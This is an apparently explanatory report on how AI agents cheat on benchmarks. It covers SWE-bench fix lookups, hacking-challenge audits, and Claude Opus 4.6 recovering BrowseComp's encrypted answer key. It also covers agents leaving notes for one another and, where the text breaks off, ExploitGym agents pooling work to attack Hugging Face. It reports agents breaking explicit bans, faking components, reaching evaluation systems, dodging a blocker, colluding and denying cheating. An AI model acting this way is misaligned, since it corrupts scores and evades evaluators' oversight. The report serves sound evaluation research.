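Researchers who count lookups also disagree about what qualifies as cheating. Gui treats listing a project's full history as normal engineering and does not count reproducing a fix from memory as cheating. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) counts both as exploits.

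Ludwig and colleagues, at Nvidia, also tested what happens when the prompt does forbid retrieval. They ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual with and without a ban, and with the network open or closed. The ban listed the forbidden sources, including the original project, later snapshots and the model's own memory of the code, and warned that a solution based on them would not count. These were the average scores, in percent:

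| Model | Open, no ban | Closed, no ban | Open, ban | Closed, ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 73.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7 | 75.1 | 75.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 79.0 |

Closing the network and imposing the ban each removed most of the advantage, and combining them changed little further. A panel of three AI judges found attempts to get the answer in 61 to 90 percent of runs with the network open and no ban. Closing the network left that range almost unchanged, but the ban cut it to between 10 and 14 percent.

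The ban may have had somewhat less effect than the judges' counts indicate. When two of the researchers read 100 runs of the Qwen model with the ban and an open network, they found attempts in 33, while the judges found them in 21. Even so, most agents stopped when told to, which suggests that much of the retrieval under ordinary prompts is not defiance. METR's instructions to o3 had much less effect, but they were shorter and named no specific method.

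Looking up a known fix when no rule forbids it is weak evidence that a model will break rules, but it still makes the score a poor measure of repair skill. An agent that keeps looking up fixes after an explicit ban raises concerns about both rule-breaking and the validity of the score.

### Training with the fix within reach

Developers also use this kind of task for reinforcement learning, where an agent that looks up the fix earns the same reward as one that works it out. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team removed the known leaks before training, including links to the online project and the later snapshots. Later in training, agents found new routes to the fix. They tried to reconnect the local copy to GitHub, or downloaded the project's history with other tools.

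Agents need the network to install packages and read documentation, so the team did not want to close it entirely. It wrote a blocker that stopped any command containing both a link to the project and a download-tool keyword, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. The report plots scores on SWE-bench Verified over the course of training, with and without this blocker. The unblocked agent learned to retrieve the true fix as it became more capable, so its scores increasingly reflected lookup as well as repair skill. When the blocker was active, the average run grew from 50 steps to 130, which the team interprets as an emerging ability to handle long tasks.

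Rogero cites the two curves as evidence that successful cheating reinforces itself in training. They support this more directly than comparisons of finished models do, because the blocker was the intended difference between the curves, but they come from one model at one company. The team says it checked transcripts by hand and found the hacking "effectively eliminated". However, a filter that looks for a project's GitHub address would not catch copies on other sites, and one agent in Cursor's audit found the answers on a mirror page.

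*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin of Poolside, describes a training run whose score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20 percent over a weekend, to about 64 percent, which would have put the model at the top of the public ranking. Poolside staff became suspicious because its results on other benchmarks had not jumped, and they traced the gain to leftover version history. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports an audit of another set of training tasks after a similar clean-up, in which agents still fetched the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. In a further set, 11 of the 19 runs that earned full reward relied on such downloads, so training on those runs would have reinforced looking up the fix.

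Gui argues that agents learn to search for answers in leaky training environments like these. Gui's evidence is that nearly every model in the study searched for an answer, mostly on the harder problems, even though the test environment contained none. That fits the Qwen result, but Gui did not examine how the developers had trained those models.

### The Berkeley audit

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an agent can get high benchmark scores by attacking the scorer. Buntz reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (2026) that the team's program scored 100 percent on six of eight agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the other two, GAIA and OSWorld, it scored about 98 percent and 73 percent.

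A separate paper by the group, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), explains that SWE-bench is vulnerable because it runs its tests in an environment that the agent's submission can alter, and accepts whatever result comes out. The researchers wrote their exploit by hand to demonstrate the flaw.

An exploit of this kind shows the highest score someone could get by studying the scorer and trying to beat it, but not whether any model has found and used the flaw during a run. Every agent on the original SWE-bench Pro images could have read the fix through the history leak, yet several models scored about the same after the leak was closed. To find out how much of a published score is false, evaluators need transcripts or reruns with the flaw repaired.

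SWE-bench Pro had a related weakness, because its scorer originally ran in the environment the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues closed the network and graded each solution a second time in a clean copy. Gemini 3.8 Flash had faked software components that it could not download in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and a model called Inkling had also faked one. All of these solutions passed in the agent's own environment and failed in the clean copy. These cases were too few to have moved the scores much in a benchmark of 642 tasks. Under the stricter procedure, Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the repaired tasks. Lookup during the test can't explain that result because the network was closed, but the fixes are older than the model, and it may have seen them in training.

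## Hacking exercises audited for cheating

Evaluators often measure a model's hacking skill with capture-the-flag challenges, which come from competitions for human security specialists. People have published solutions to many of these challenges, as they have for the bugs in SWE-bench. CAISI, AISI and the security company Dreadnode have each searched transcripts of such tests for cheating, but their figures count different things. CAISI found cheating in 0.3 percent of its logs, AISI in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs depending on the model, and Dreadnode in 37.1 percent of passes.

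### What a flag proves

Each challenge has a secret string, the flag, which a player normally obtains by exploiting a weakness in a program or by working through a set of files. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) describes the flag as proof that the player has solved the challenge, and scoring relies on this. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), the scorer for Cybench, a widely used benchmark of about 40 challenges, checks only whether the agent's answer contains the flag, and the agent gets three tries.

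The flag is the same string however the agent got it. The agent may have exploited the weakness, but it may also have copied the flag from a published solution, found it in a stray file, remembered it from training or guessed it.

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. They looked for the step at which the agent first attacked its target and the step at which the flag first appeared. Among attempts that recovered the flag, a visible attack came first in 62 percent on Cybench, the lowest share, and in up to 87 percent on the other benchmarks.

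Some of the remaining cases were not cheating. Human reviewers examined 127 flags that first appeared in a model's written reasoning and concluded that the model had worked out 115 and remembered nine from training. In other cases the flag came from the target without any recorded attack, which can happen when a challenge is easy enough that the agent can read the flag directly. So the 38 percent of Cybench flags without a visible attack are unverified, and the share that agents got by cheating could be much smaller.

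### CAISI's 0.3 percent

CAISI's audit, published in late 2025, covered logs it had collected for other purposes. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how three AI reviewers read each transcript along with the score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. They rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections whose ratings averaged at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating. Providing the intended solutions helped because flags can be hidden in so many ways that the AI reviewers had been mistaking legitimate solutions for shortcuts.

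On Cybench, CAISI found four instances where an agent passed by using a flag or walkthrough from the web, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. It found none for the other models, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Hamin and Edelman give the rate as 0.3 percent of logs and call it a lower bound. If that rate counts only those four instances, CAISI had roughly 1,100 to 1,600 Cybench logs.

The 0.3 percent covers only web searches. CAISI gives no rate for the agents that found a flag in a configuration file.

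The figure also leaves out failed attempts, which were much more common. Every model tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and some guessed in most of their attempts, always without success. CAISI lists these guesses as unsuccessful cheating, but under Dreadnode's rules, submitting an invented flag is not cheating.

The cheating rate depended heavily on the benchmark, even with the same reviewers and the same definition. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where GPT-4o had flooded a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, 4.8 percent of logs contained a cheated pass, 16 times the Cybench rate. Several models exploited the same loopholes in the CVE-Bench tasks.

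CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it had not told the models they couldn't look up Cybench solutions. It has since added rules to its prompts and restricted internet access in its hacking tests to software packages and a list of approved sites. It decided against blocking the internet completely because agents also used it legitimately, for example to read documentation or look up the factors of large numbers in cryptography challenges.

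### AISI's five models

AISI's study of July 2026 counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Its hacking tasks also end in a flag, but each has a defined scope and explicit rules, and AISI did not prompt any model to cheat. These are the rates from AISI's chart, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives them:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
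|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each model made 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. If those runs were independent, chance could explain the gaps between the three OpenAI models but not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. But the runs may not be fully independent. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's suite contains 95 narrow hacking tasks, and 475 is five times 95. If each model tried every task five times, a few tasks where cheating is especially likely could account for much of a model's cheating rate.

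An AI monitor read the actions and reasoning in every run. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had found. AISI doesn't report that estimate but treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

The attempts included searching the web for solutions, attacking computers outside the task and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve by misconfiguring it. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. (A later, separate incident is covered in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).) The case fits METR's finding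 that agents cheat when they are stuck, since the model had no honest way to finish.

AISI saw no clear link between capability and cheating, and suggests that the details of each model's training matter more. Digital Watch gives pass rates on AISI's expert-level tasks for four of the five models: 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4, 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview and 48.6 percent for Opus 4.7. The stronger model from each company cheated slightly less often, but the differences could be due to chance, and five models from two companies are too few to rule out a link.

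These rates don't show that AISI's published capability scores are inflated. Its staff read transcripts by hand before publishing them, and to the best of their knowledge no model cheated to get any of the reported results.

### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

AISI also tested two ways to catch cheating that need fewer resources. The simpler one was to ask the model afterwards whether it had done anything suspicious or forbidden. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. OpenAI's o3 had been more forthcoming when METR asked about its plans, but only on some tasks.

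AISI then looked for signs of cheating in the chain of thought. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 had written no reasoning for the action in 87 percent of its cheating cases, while in 40 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, the reasoning was available but gave no sign of anything unauthorised. Opus 4.7 adjusts how much reasoning it writes at each step and can write none. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

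Thinking about the rules did not always stop a model from breaking them. In one run, Sol considered whether an action would violate the rules, then took a different forbidden action. A reviewer who relies on the chain of thought will therefore miss many cases, although the transcript still records what the agent did.

### Dreadnode's three prompts

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested whether instructions can prevent cheating. At Dreadnode, they ran 22 models from seven developers on 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty, with a limit of 30 minutes or 1,000 steps. The agents had a command line, Python and tools for searching and reading the web. Each model tried each challenge once under each of three prompts, for 1,518 runs in total:

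- The baseline prompt didn't mention cheating.
- The standard prompt told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching the web for the solution or reading the flag from the test's own files.
- The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions in more detail, said that the evaluators were monitoring the run, and warned that any violation meant automatic failure even with the correct flag.

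Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every transcript. It tended to miss cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. A second program therefore searched for signs of cheating, such as the name of a competition in a web query. The judge then reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. The experimenters did not measure the judge's accuracy in advance. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the 22 models tested, so it judged its own runs, though the pattern search and human review limit how much any leniency could have affected the results.

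The results exclude 23 runs by Grok 4.20 under the standard prompt, because the model mostly stopped without doing anything:

| Prompt | Runs | Passes | Passes without cheating | Passes with cheating | Runs with any attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 506 | 210 (41.5%) | 132 (26.1%) | 78 (15.4%) | 33.0% |
| Standard | 483 | 204 (42.2%) | 174 (36.0%) | 30 (6.2%) | 18.6% |
| Severe | 506 | 185 (36.6%) | 174 (34.4%) | 11 (2.2%) | 8.5% |

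Dreadnode's 37.1 percent is 78 divided by 210. At baseline, 21 of the 22 models tried to cheat at least once.

Prompts reduced web searches far more than other kinds of cheating. Runs with a forbidden web search or download fell from 161 at baseline to 25 under the severe prompt. Runs in which the agent looked for the flag in its own test environment rose from 15 to 20, and seven models that hadn't done this at baseline did under the severe prompt. The rise is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the prompt reduced this kind of cheating.

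In seven runs under the severe prompt, the model mentioned the ban before breaking it. Qwen 3.6 Plus spent about 145 messages on one cryptography challenge, came across a published solution and wrote that it should not read it. After roughly 80 more unsuccessful messages, it opened the solution and used it to get the flag.

The instructions did not demonstrably make any model cheat more, although Dreadnode first reported that they had. Kouremetis and colleagues wrote in the paper's original abstract that four models "showed backfire effects", and Kouremetis (2026) repeated the claim in a blog post also titled *Every Model Cheats*. The claim does not appear in the paper's current version. Each model tried each challenge only once per prompt, and even when a model cheated under neither of two prompts, its result differed between them 18.9 percent of the time. The experimenters conclude that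 a difference of four challenges or fewer out of 23 could be chance, and most of the increases were smaller than that. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, which tried to cheat on 7 challenges at baseline and 16 under the standard prompt. However, its sessions under the standard prompt were unusually long, and the increase was not statistically significant after the experimenters corrected for multiple comparisons. It didn't cheat at all under the severe prompt.

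### Pass rate and honest solve rate

The pass rate counts every correct flag, while the solve rate counts only those from runs with no sign of cheating. At baseline, the pass rate was 41.5 percent and the solve rate was 26.1 percent. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating and argue that evaluators should report the solve rate as the measure of genuine ability.

But the solve rate, like METR's standard rule, understates ability when models cheat on challenges they could have solved. When the prompt banned cheating, honest solves rose from 132 to 174, an increase equal to more than half of the 78 passes that had involved cheating. Only two of GPT-5.4's ten baseline passes were honest, so Dreadnode describes its score as inflated fivefold, but under the standard prompt it solved nine challenges honestly. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 honest solves to 20. The 22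 models' honest ability on these challenges is probably closer to the 34 to 36 percent they achieved under the two bans than to either baseline figure.

Cheating made up for a lack of ability on some challenges and saved effort on others. Five challenges accounted for 40 of the 78 baseline passes with cheating, and no model solved any of the five honestly at baseline. On three of them, models passed 20 times with cheating at baseline but solved them honestly only once in 129 runs under the two bans. On the other two, models also passed 20 times with cheating at baseline, but they had nine honest solves under the severe prompt alone.

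In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages trying to get past a web server's access controls before it searched for a published solution. In another, Opus 4.8 gave up on solving a different challenge itself after fewer than 40 messages. It noted that the program was complex and that the challenge came from a known competition, then downloaded the organisers' solutions.

These differences matter for the scores that developers publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all evaluate their models' hacking skills, but Kouremetis and colleagues found no report that any of them had checked the results for cheating. Anthropic had called Cybench "saturated" because Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of it. In Dreadnode's runs, Opus 4.6 passed 20 of the 23 challenges at baseline, 15 of them honestly, and solved 17 honestly under the severe prompt. Dreadnode allowed only one short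 attempt at each challenge, so its lower score doesn't show that Anthropic's was wrong, but it suggests that the benchmark could still measure improvement.

### From 0.3 to 37.1 percent

The audits differed in almost every respect that could affect the rate:

| | CAISI | AISI | Dreadnode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40 from Cybench | Its own hacking tasks | 23 from Cybench |
| Models | At least 11, the newest GPT-5 | 5 | 22 |
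| Internet | Through command line and Python | Open in at least some tasks | Dedicated search tools as well |
| Ban on cheating in the prompt | No | Yes, explicit rules | In two of three conditions |
| What counts | Cheating that produced a pass | Any attempt | Any attempt, even a fruitless search |
| Denominator | All logs | All runs | Passes for 37.1%, runs for 33.0% |
| Reviewer | Three AI models, then people | One AI monitor, tested on known cases | AI judge and pattern search, then people |

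Dreadnode's 37.1 percent is about 124 times CAISI's 0.3 percent. Part of the gap arises because CAISI divided by all its logs, including failed runs, while Dreadnode divided by passing runs. Dividing Dreadnode's 78 cases by all 506 baseline runs lowers its rate by a factor of 2.4, to 15.4 percent, which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate.

Dreadnode's broader definition explains some of the rest. It counted a pass as cheated if the transcript contained any forbidden action, even a search that returned nothing, whereas CAISI counted only cheating that led directly to the solution. Nobody has rescored Dreadnode's runs by CAISI's rule. But models almost never solved three of the challenges honestly, so the 20 baseline passes on those three very probably depended on cheating. Those passes alone are 4 percent of baseline runs, or 13 times CAISI's rate.

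Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' standard instructions may already suppress some cheating. Such instructions can't explain the gap with CAISI, because its Cybench prompts also had no rule against looking up solutions.

The remaining possible explanations are the tools, the models and the choice of challenges. Lee and colleagues, who used a different set of challenges, found that tools can have a large effect. They added web search to an existing agent and told it to begin each challenge with a search, as human competitors often do. Its success rate rose from 12.6 to 24.1 percent, and its logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 of which copied a flag from an outside source. Dreadnode's models were also newer than CAISI's, and the only two models that CAISI caught cheating were among the most capable it had tested. Because the tools, models and challenges all differed,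 the published figures can't show how much each contributed.

AISI's rates are easier to compare with Dreadnode's, since both organisations counted attempts across all runs and three models appear in both studies:

| Model | AISI | Dreadnode, baseline | Dreadnode, standard | Dreadnode, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
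| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

For each model, AISI's rate lies between Dreadnode's baseline and severe rates, which is plausible for tasks with explicit rules. Each run accounts for 4.3 points in Dreadnode's columns, so the lowest figures there reflect only one or two runs. GPT-5.5 cheated more often than Opus 4.7 in AISI's tests but half as often in Dreadnode's baseline, so a ranking of models by cheating rate may not carry over from one set of tasks to another.

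## Claude Opus 4.6 on the BrowseComp web-search test

CAISI and Cursor could block most of the web for their agents, which needed it mainly for software packages and documentation. Evaluators can't do that in a test of web search, such as the widely used BrowseComp, because the agent has to search the open web, where the test's answers may also appear. In March 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of how Claude Opus 4.6 had reached some of its BrowseComp answers, and lowered two of the scores it had announced in February.

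### How BrowseComp works

OpenAI introduced BrowseComp in 2025 to test whether agents can keep looking for facts that are hard to find, as *From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research* (2025) describes. It has 1,266 questions. According to *LakeQA* (2026), the question writers started with a known fact and added conditions until only that fact met them all. An invented example would ask for a novel whose author once taught at a school that burned down and whose translator won a chess tournament. The writers then checked that a few simple web searches didn't reveal the answer and that leading AI models of the time couldn't find it. If another person found it within ten minutes, the writers made the question harder.

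BrowseComp is easy to score because each question has one short answer to compare with the key. As with the flag in a hacking challenge, a correct answer doesn't show how the agent got it. OpenAI published the answer key in encrypted form, which keeps the answers out of ordinary search results, but people who know an answer can still post it elsewhere.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives results for two set-ups. In one, a single agent searched the web, opened pages and ran code, using up to 10 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In the other, a coordinating agent with no tools of its own divided the work among subagents, which did the searching. Raising the single agent's limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens helped substantially on very hard questions. A higher limit also gives an agent more time to come across a shortcut.

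### Nine leaks and two recovered answers

In the multi-agent set-up, Anthropic found 11 questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. For nine of them, the agent came across an answer that had already leaked onto the web. For the other two, the model guessed that it was taking a test, worked out which one and recovered the answer key.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* recounts how these two cases began as ordinary searches. In one, the model processed about 30 million tokens across dozens of sites and twelve languages, and hundreds of searches failed. The question was so specific that the model began to suspect it was contrived. It first considered GAIA, another benchmark for AI agents, and ruled it out after checking 122 of its questions. It also considered that the question might have no answer and be meant to test whether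 an AI would admit defeat. Eventually it identified BrowseComp, worked out from public material how to decode the answers, and decoded them. The model confirmed the decoded answer with a normal web search in one case and submitted it directly in the other.

One of these runs used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026). The single agent's limit of 10 million tokens would have stopped it much earlier.

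On 16 further questions, the model tried to recover the key but failed, for example because it was blocked by a login requirement or its tools couldn't read a file. In four cases it stopped looking for the answer and searched only for the benchmark, and it never gave a usable answer. Recognising a test can therefore lower a score as well as raise it, although the model may have had little chance on those questions anyway after so many failed searches.

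Anthropic doesn't class the behaviour as an alignment failure, because it had placed no restrictions on how the model could search. Under CAISI's definition it would still be cheating, like looking up a known bug fix, because BrowseComp is meant to measure skill at finding obscure facts. Experiments had already shown that models can often tell a test from real use, but Anthropic knows of no earlier case of a model working out which benchmark it was taking and then solving the benchmark itself.

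The Decoder gives the rate of such cases as 0.87 percent in the multi-agent set-up and 0.24 percent for a single agent. Those rates equal 11 and 3 of the 1,266 questions, so they cover every unintended solution that Anthropic's new check found, including ordinary leaks. The two successful recoveries of the key are 0.16 percent of the questions, and all 18 attempts are 1.4 percent.

Several subagents searching at once probably visit more pages than one agent does, which might explain the higher multi-agent rate. But with only 14 cases, the difference could also be chance. If both set-ups were equally prone to unintended solutions, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would still occur about 6 percent of the time.

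### Traces on shopping sites

Anthropic also found that search agents were changing the web they searched. Some shopping sites automatically turn each search query into a permanent page. An agent might enter a query that combines several clues from a BrowseComp question with a guess about the answer. Even if no products match, the site creates a page whose address contains the query, and search engines can index that page. A later agent working on the same question is likely to write a similar query and may find the page. It can then read the earlier agent's guess or see how that agent broke the question into parts.

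One agent recognised that several AI agents had searched for the same puzzle before it and had left what it called "cached query trails on commercial websites". It noted that these pages were not real matches for its search.

This is also contamination between runs, but it is harder to prevent than the leftover version history that gave Claude an advantage in Anthropic's internal tests. Giving each run a clean environment doesn't remove a page from a shop's website. The evaluator doesn't control that site, and anyone else running BrowseComp may also encounter the page. Anthropic found that blocking particular web addresses wasn't enough, and each new evaluation can create more pages.

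Anthropic showed that these pages exist and that agents come across them, but it did not show that they affect scores, which would have required comparing agents that could reach such pages with agents that couldn't. The pages hold queries, not verified answers, so an earlier agent's guess could mislead a later agent as easily as help it. They might also reveal that a question comes from a test. Anthropic says the 18 attempts to recover the answer key arose independently, but that would be less certain if some of those agents had seen traces of earlier agents.

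Agents have also deliberately left messages on the public web. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published by collusion.wiki in September 2026, documents about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents used the posts to share answers and other information during a web-retrieval task.

### The two score corrections

Anthropic revised the system card on March 6, 2026, after an improved detection program found the unintended solutions. For the single-agent set-up, Anthropic marked the three answers as wrong without rerunning the questions. For the multi-agent set-up, it blocked the leaks and reran all 11 questions, and the model got eight right.

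The card gives only percentages, but with 1,266 questions they translate into whole numbers of correct answers:

| | Single agent | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1,063 (83.97%) | 1,099 (86.81%) |
| Unintended solutions found | 3 | 11 |
| Still correct after a rerun | no rerun | 8 |
| Corrected score | 1,060 (83.73%) | 1,096 (86.57%) |
| Score with all unintended solutions marked wrong | 1,060 (83.73%) | 1,088 (85.94%) |

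Anthropic's arithmetic is right. Both scores fell by 0.24 points because each lost three correct answers, although for different reasons, so the multi-agent lead stayed at 36 questions, or 2.8 points. If Anthropic had marked all 11 multi-agent answers wrong, as it did with the single agent's three, the lead would have shrunk to 28 questions, or 2.2 points. If it had rerun the single agent's three questions, that agent might have regained up to three answers, leaving a lead of 33 to 36 questions. Rerunning has its own bias, and the choice between rerunning questions and marking answers wrong can change the lead by more than either correction changed its own score.

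None of this meaningfully changes the estimate of the model's overall ability. With 1,266 questions, the margin of error for scores of this size is about two points in each direction, roughly eight times the correction.

In the reruns, the model usually found the answer without the leaks that Anthropic had blocked. Its three failures don't show that it needed the leaks on those questions, because a system that solves 86.6 percent of questions would fail at least three out of 11 typical ones about one time in six by chance. The first runs may also have left traces on the web that the rerun agents searched.

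Anthropic re-verified only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so its published scores for lower token limits may still include unintended solutions. An earlier version of the detection program had missed the three single-agent cases.

Anthropic used a similar procedure for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. It blocked a list of sites and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 flag transcripts in which the model seemed to have retrieved an answer. After people checked the flagged transcripts, Anthropic scored the confirmed cases as incorrect. In February 2026 the improved program found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1 to 53.0 percent.

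### Scale AI's study and what followed

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, August 2025) described how a search agent can retrieve a test question together with its answer. The Scale AI researchers tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA, benchmarks that were not designed to test web search. They automatically flagged any question for which the agent had retrieved a Hugging Face page whose address contained the benchmark's name.

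The study found that this happened on about 3 percent of questions. The rate was about 3.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0 to 1.2 percent on SimpleQA and 1.9 to 4.2 percent on GPQA. In one transcript, an agent replaced the answer it had calculated with the one in a copied dataset. Blocking Hugging Face led to the 15 percent drop that NIST cites, but only on the affected questions. That amounts to about half a point of the total score on Humanity's Last Exam.

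Han and colleagues acknowledged that their check would miss leaks on other sites. They also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the dataset pages. They recommended BrowseComp as a better benchmark for search agents, and warned that publishing agents' search logs could spread a benchmark's contents further.

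Later work measured more carefully whether agents benefit from the benchmark material they find. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six medical benchmarks, mainly using the agent Tongyi Deep Research. They distinguished search results that only pointed to benchmark-related sites, pages that contained the question, and pages that contained both question and answer. When benchmark-related links appeared in the results, the agent's accuracy was higher on four benchmarks and lower on two. Finding the answer had a much clearer effect. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent's current answer was right 8 percent of the time just before it retrieved a leaked answer and 90 percent of the time just after.

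Wang and colleagues conclude from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4 percent. The figure matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8 percent) and on those where no benchmark-related link appeared (20.8 percent). But the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. The agent found a question with its answer in only three of the 149 cases, so leaked answers can explain at most 2 points.

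Exposure can also be common but make little difference to scores. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99 percent with web search and 97 percent without. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) treats an agent's ability to reach benchmark material as an opportunity for contamination, not as evidence that the agent used the material.

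Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, applied this kind of check to BrowseComp itself in October 2026. They searched the transcripts of five open agents for benchmark-related requests, and an AI judge then checked whether the retrieved page matched the question. They also measured accuracy with the leaks blocked:

| Agent | Runs with a leak | Original score | Score with leaks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
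| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 63.4% | 58.3% |

With the leaks blocked, the agents still answered between 47 and 76 percent of the affected questions correctly. Like Opus 4.6, they could have found many of the leaked answers anyway. Marking every leaked answer wrong would have lowered Agents-A1's score by about 10 points instead of 5.

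Some agents had read published logs, including final answers, from earlier agents working on the same questions, as Han and colleagues had feared. Unlike with the shopping pages, a later agent could take the solution straight from these logs. Another agent found an online discussion that corrected one of BrowseComp's answers. The agent repeated the correction in its reasoning, but the scorer marked its final answer wrong.

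Pang and colleagues also developed a competing agent, but give no leak rate for it. Other choices in the set-up can also affect scores. Their agent solved 54.5 percent of BrowseComp at the first attempt and 61.6 percent when allowed up to four restarts after running out of steps. That gain is larger than the effect of leaks on any of the five agents they audited.

A model's memory may distort BrowseComp scores more than leaks do. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28 percent of the questions without any web access. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports 44.5 percent for MiniMax M2.5, counting a question as solved if any of four tries was right. Broad general knowledge may be enough to answer these questions, even if a model never saw the benchmark in training. But an agent that guesses the answer from memory and then uses the web to confirm it has done little of the searching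 that BrowseComp is supposed to measure.

Researchers have tried two kinds of replacement for BrowseComp. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) swaps the live web for a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Agents confined to it can't find leaked answers online or leave traces for later agents, but the questions still come from BrowseComp, so models may still remember answers from training. *LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 new questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Every model tested scored below 2 percent without tools, and scores with web search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. People needed about the same effort for both sets of questions, which suggests that the new ones are not simply harder.

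New questions also become less useful as tests when answers spread online and models learn the facts. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) addresses this by generating its 800 questions automatically, which makes it easy to replace those that have become too exposed.

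## OpenAI's ExploitGym runs of July 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test deliberately left notes for one another, and the notes changed what hundreds of other runs did. OpenAI had meant the runs to be separate, but about 1,200 agents pooled their work, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. By contrast, search agents left traces on shopping sites by accident, and Anthropic did not show that those traces changed any score.

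This was a failure of measurement as well as the security incident that most coverage described. OpenAI had started the runs to find out how well its models could hack, but the results of the runs depended on one another in ways that nobody has fully worked out.

### The benchmark and the package store

ExploitGym, which Willison dates to May 2026, gives an agent a program and a known weakness in it. The agent must turn the weakness into a working attack that retrieves a flag. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, by abstatisticalconsulting, reports that the benchmark's standard prompt requires the attack to use the given weakness. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found the same rule in OpenAI's instructions. Getting the flag another way is therefore cheating under all of the METR, AISI and CAISI definitions, unlike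 looking up a bug fix when no rule forbade it.

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, an isolated environment without direct internet access. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a program that keeps copies of software packages and fetches new ones from the web. All the containers used the same package store. An agent could write entries into the store with little more than the permission needed to install packages, and other agents could read those entries.

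Two models took part in the attack. The main one was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities.

### From a missing file to a message board

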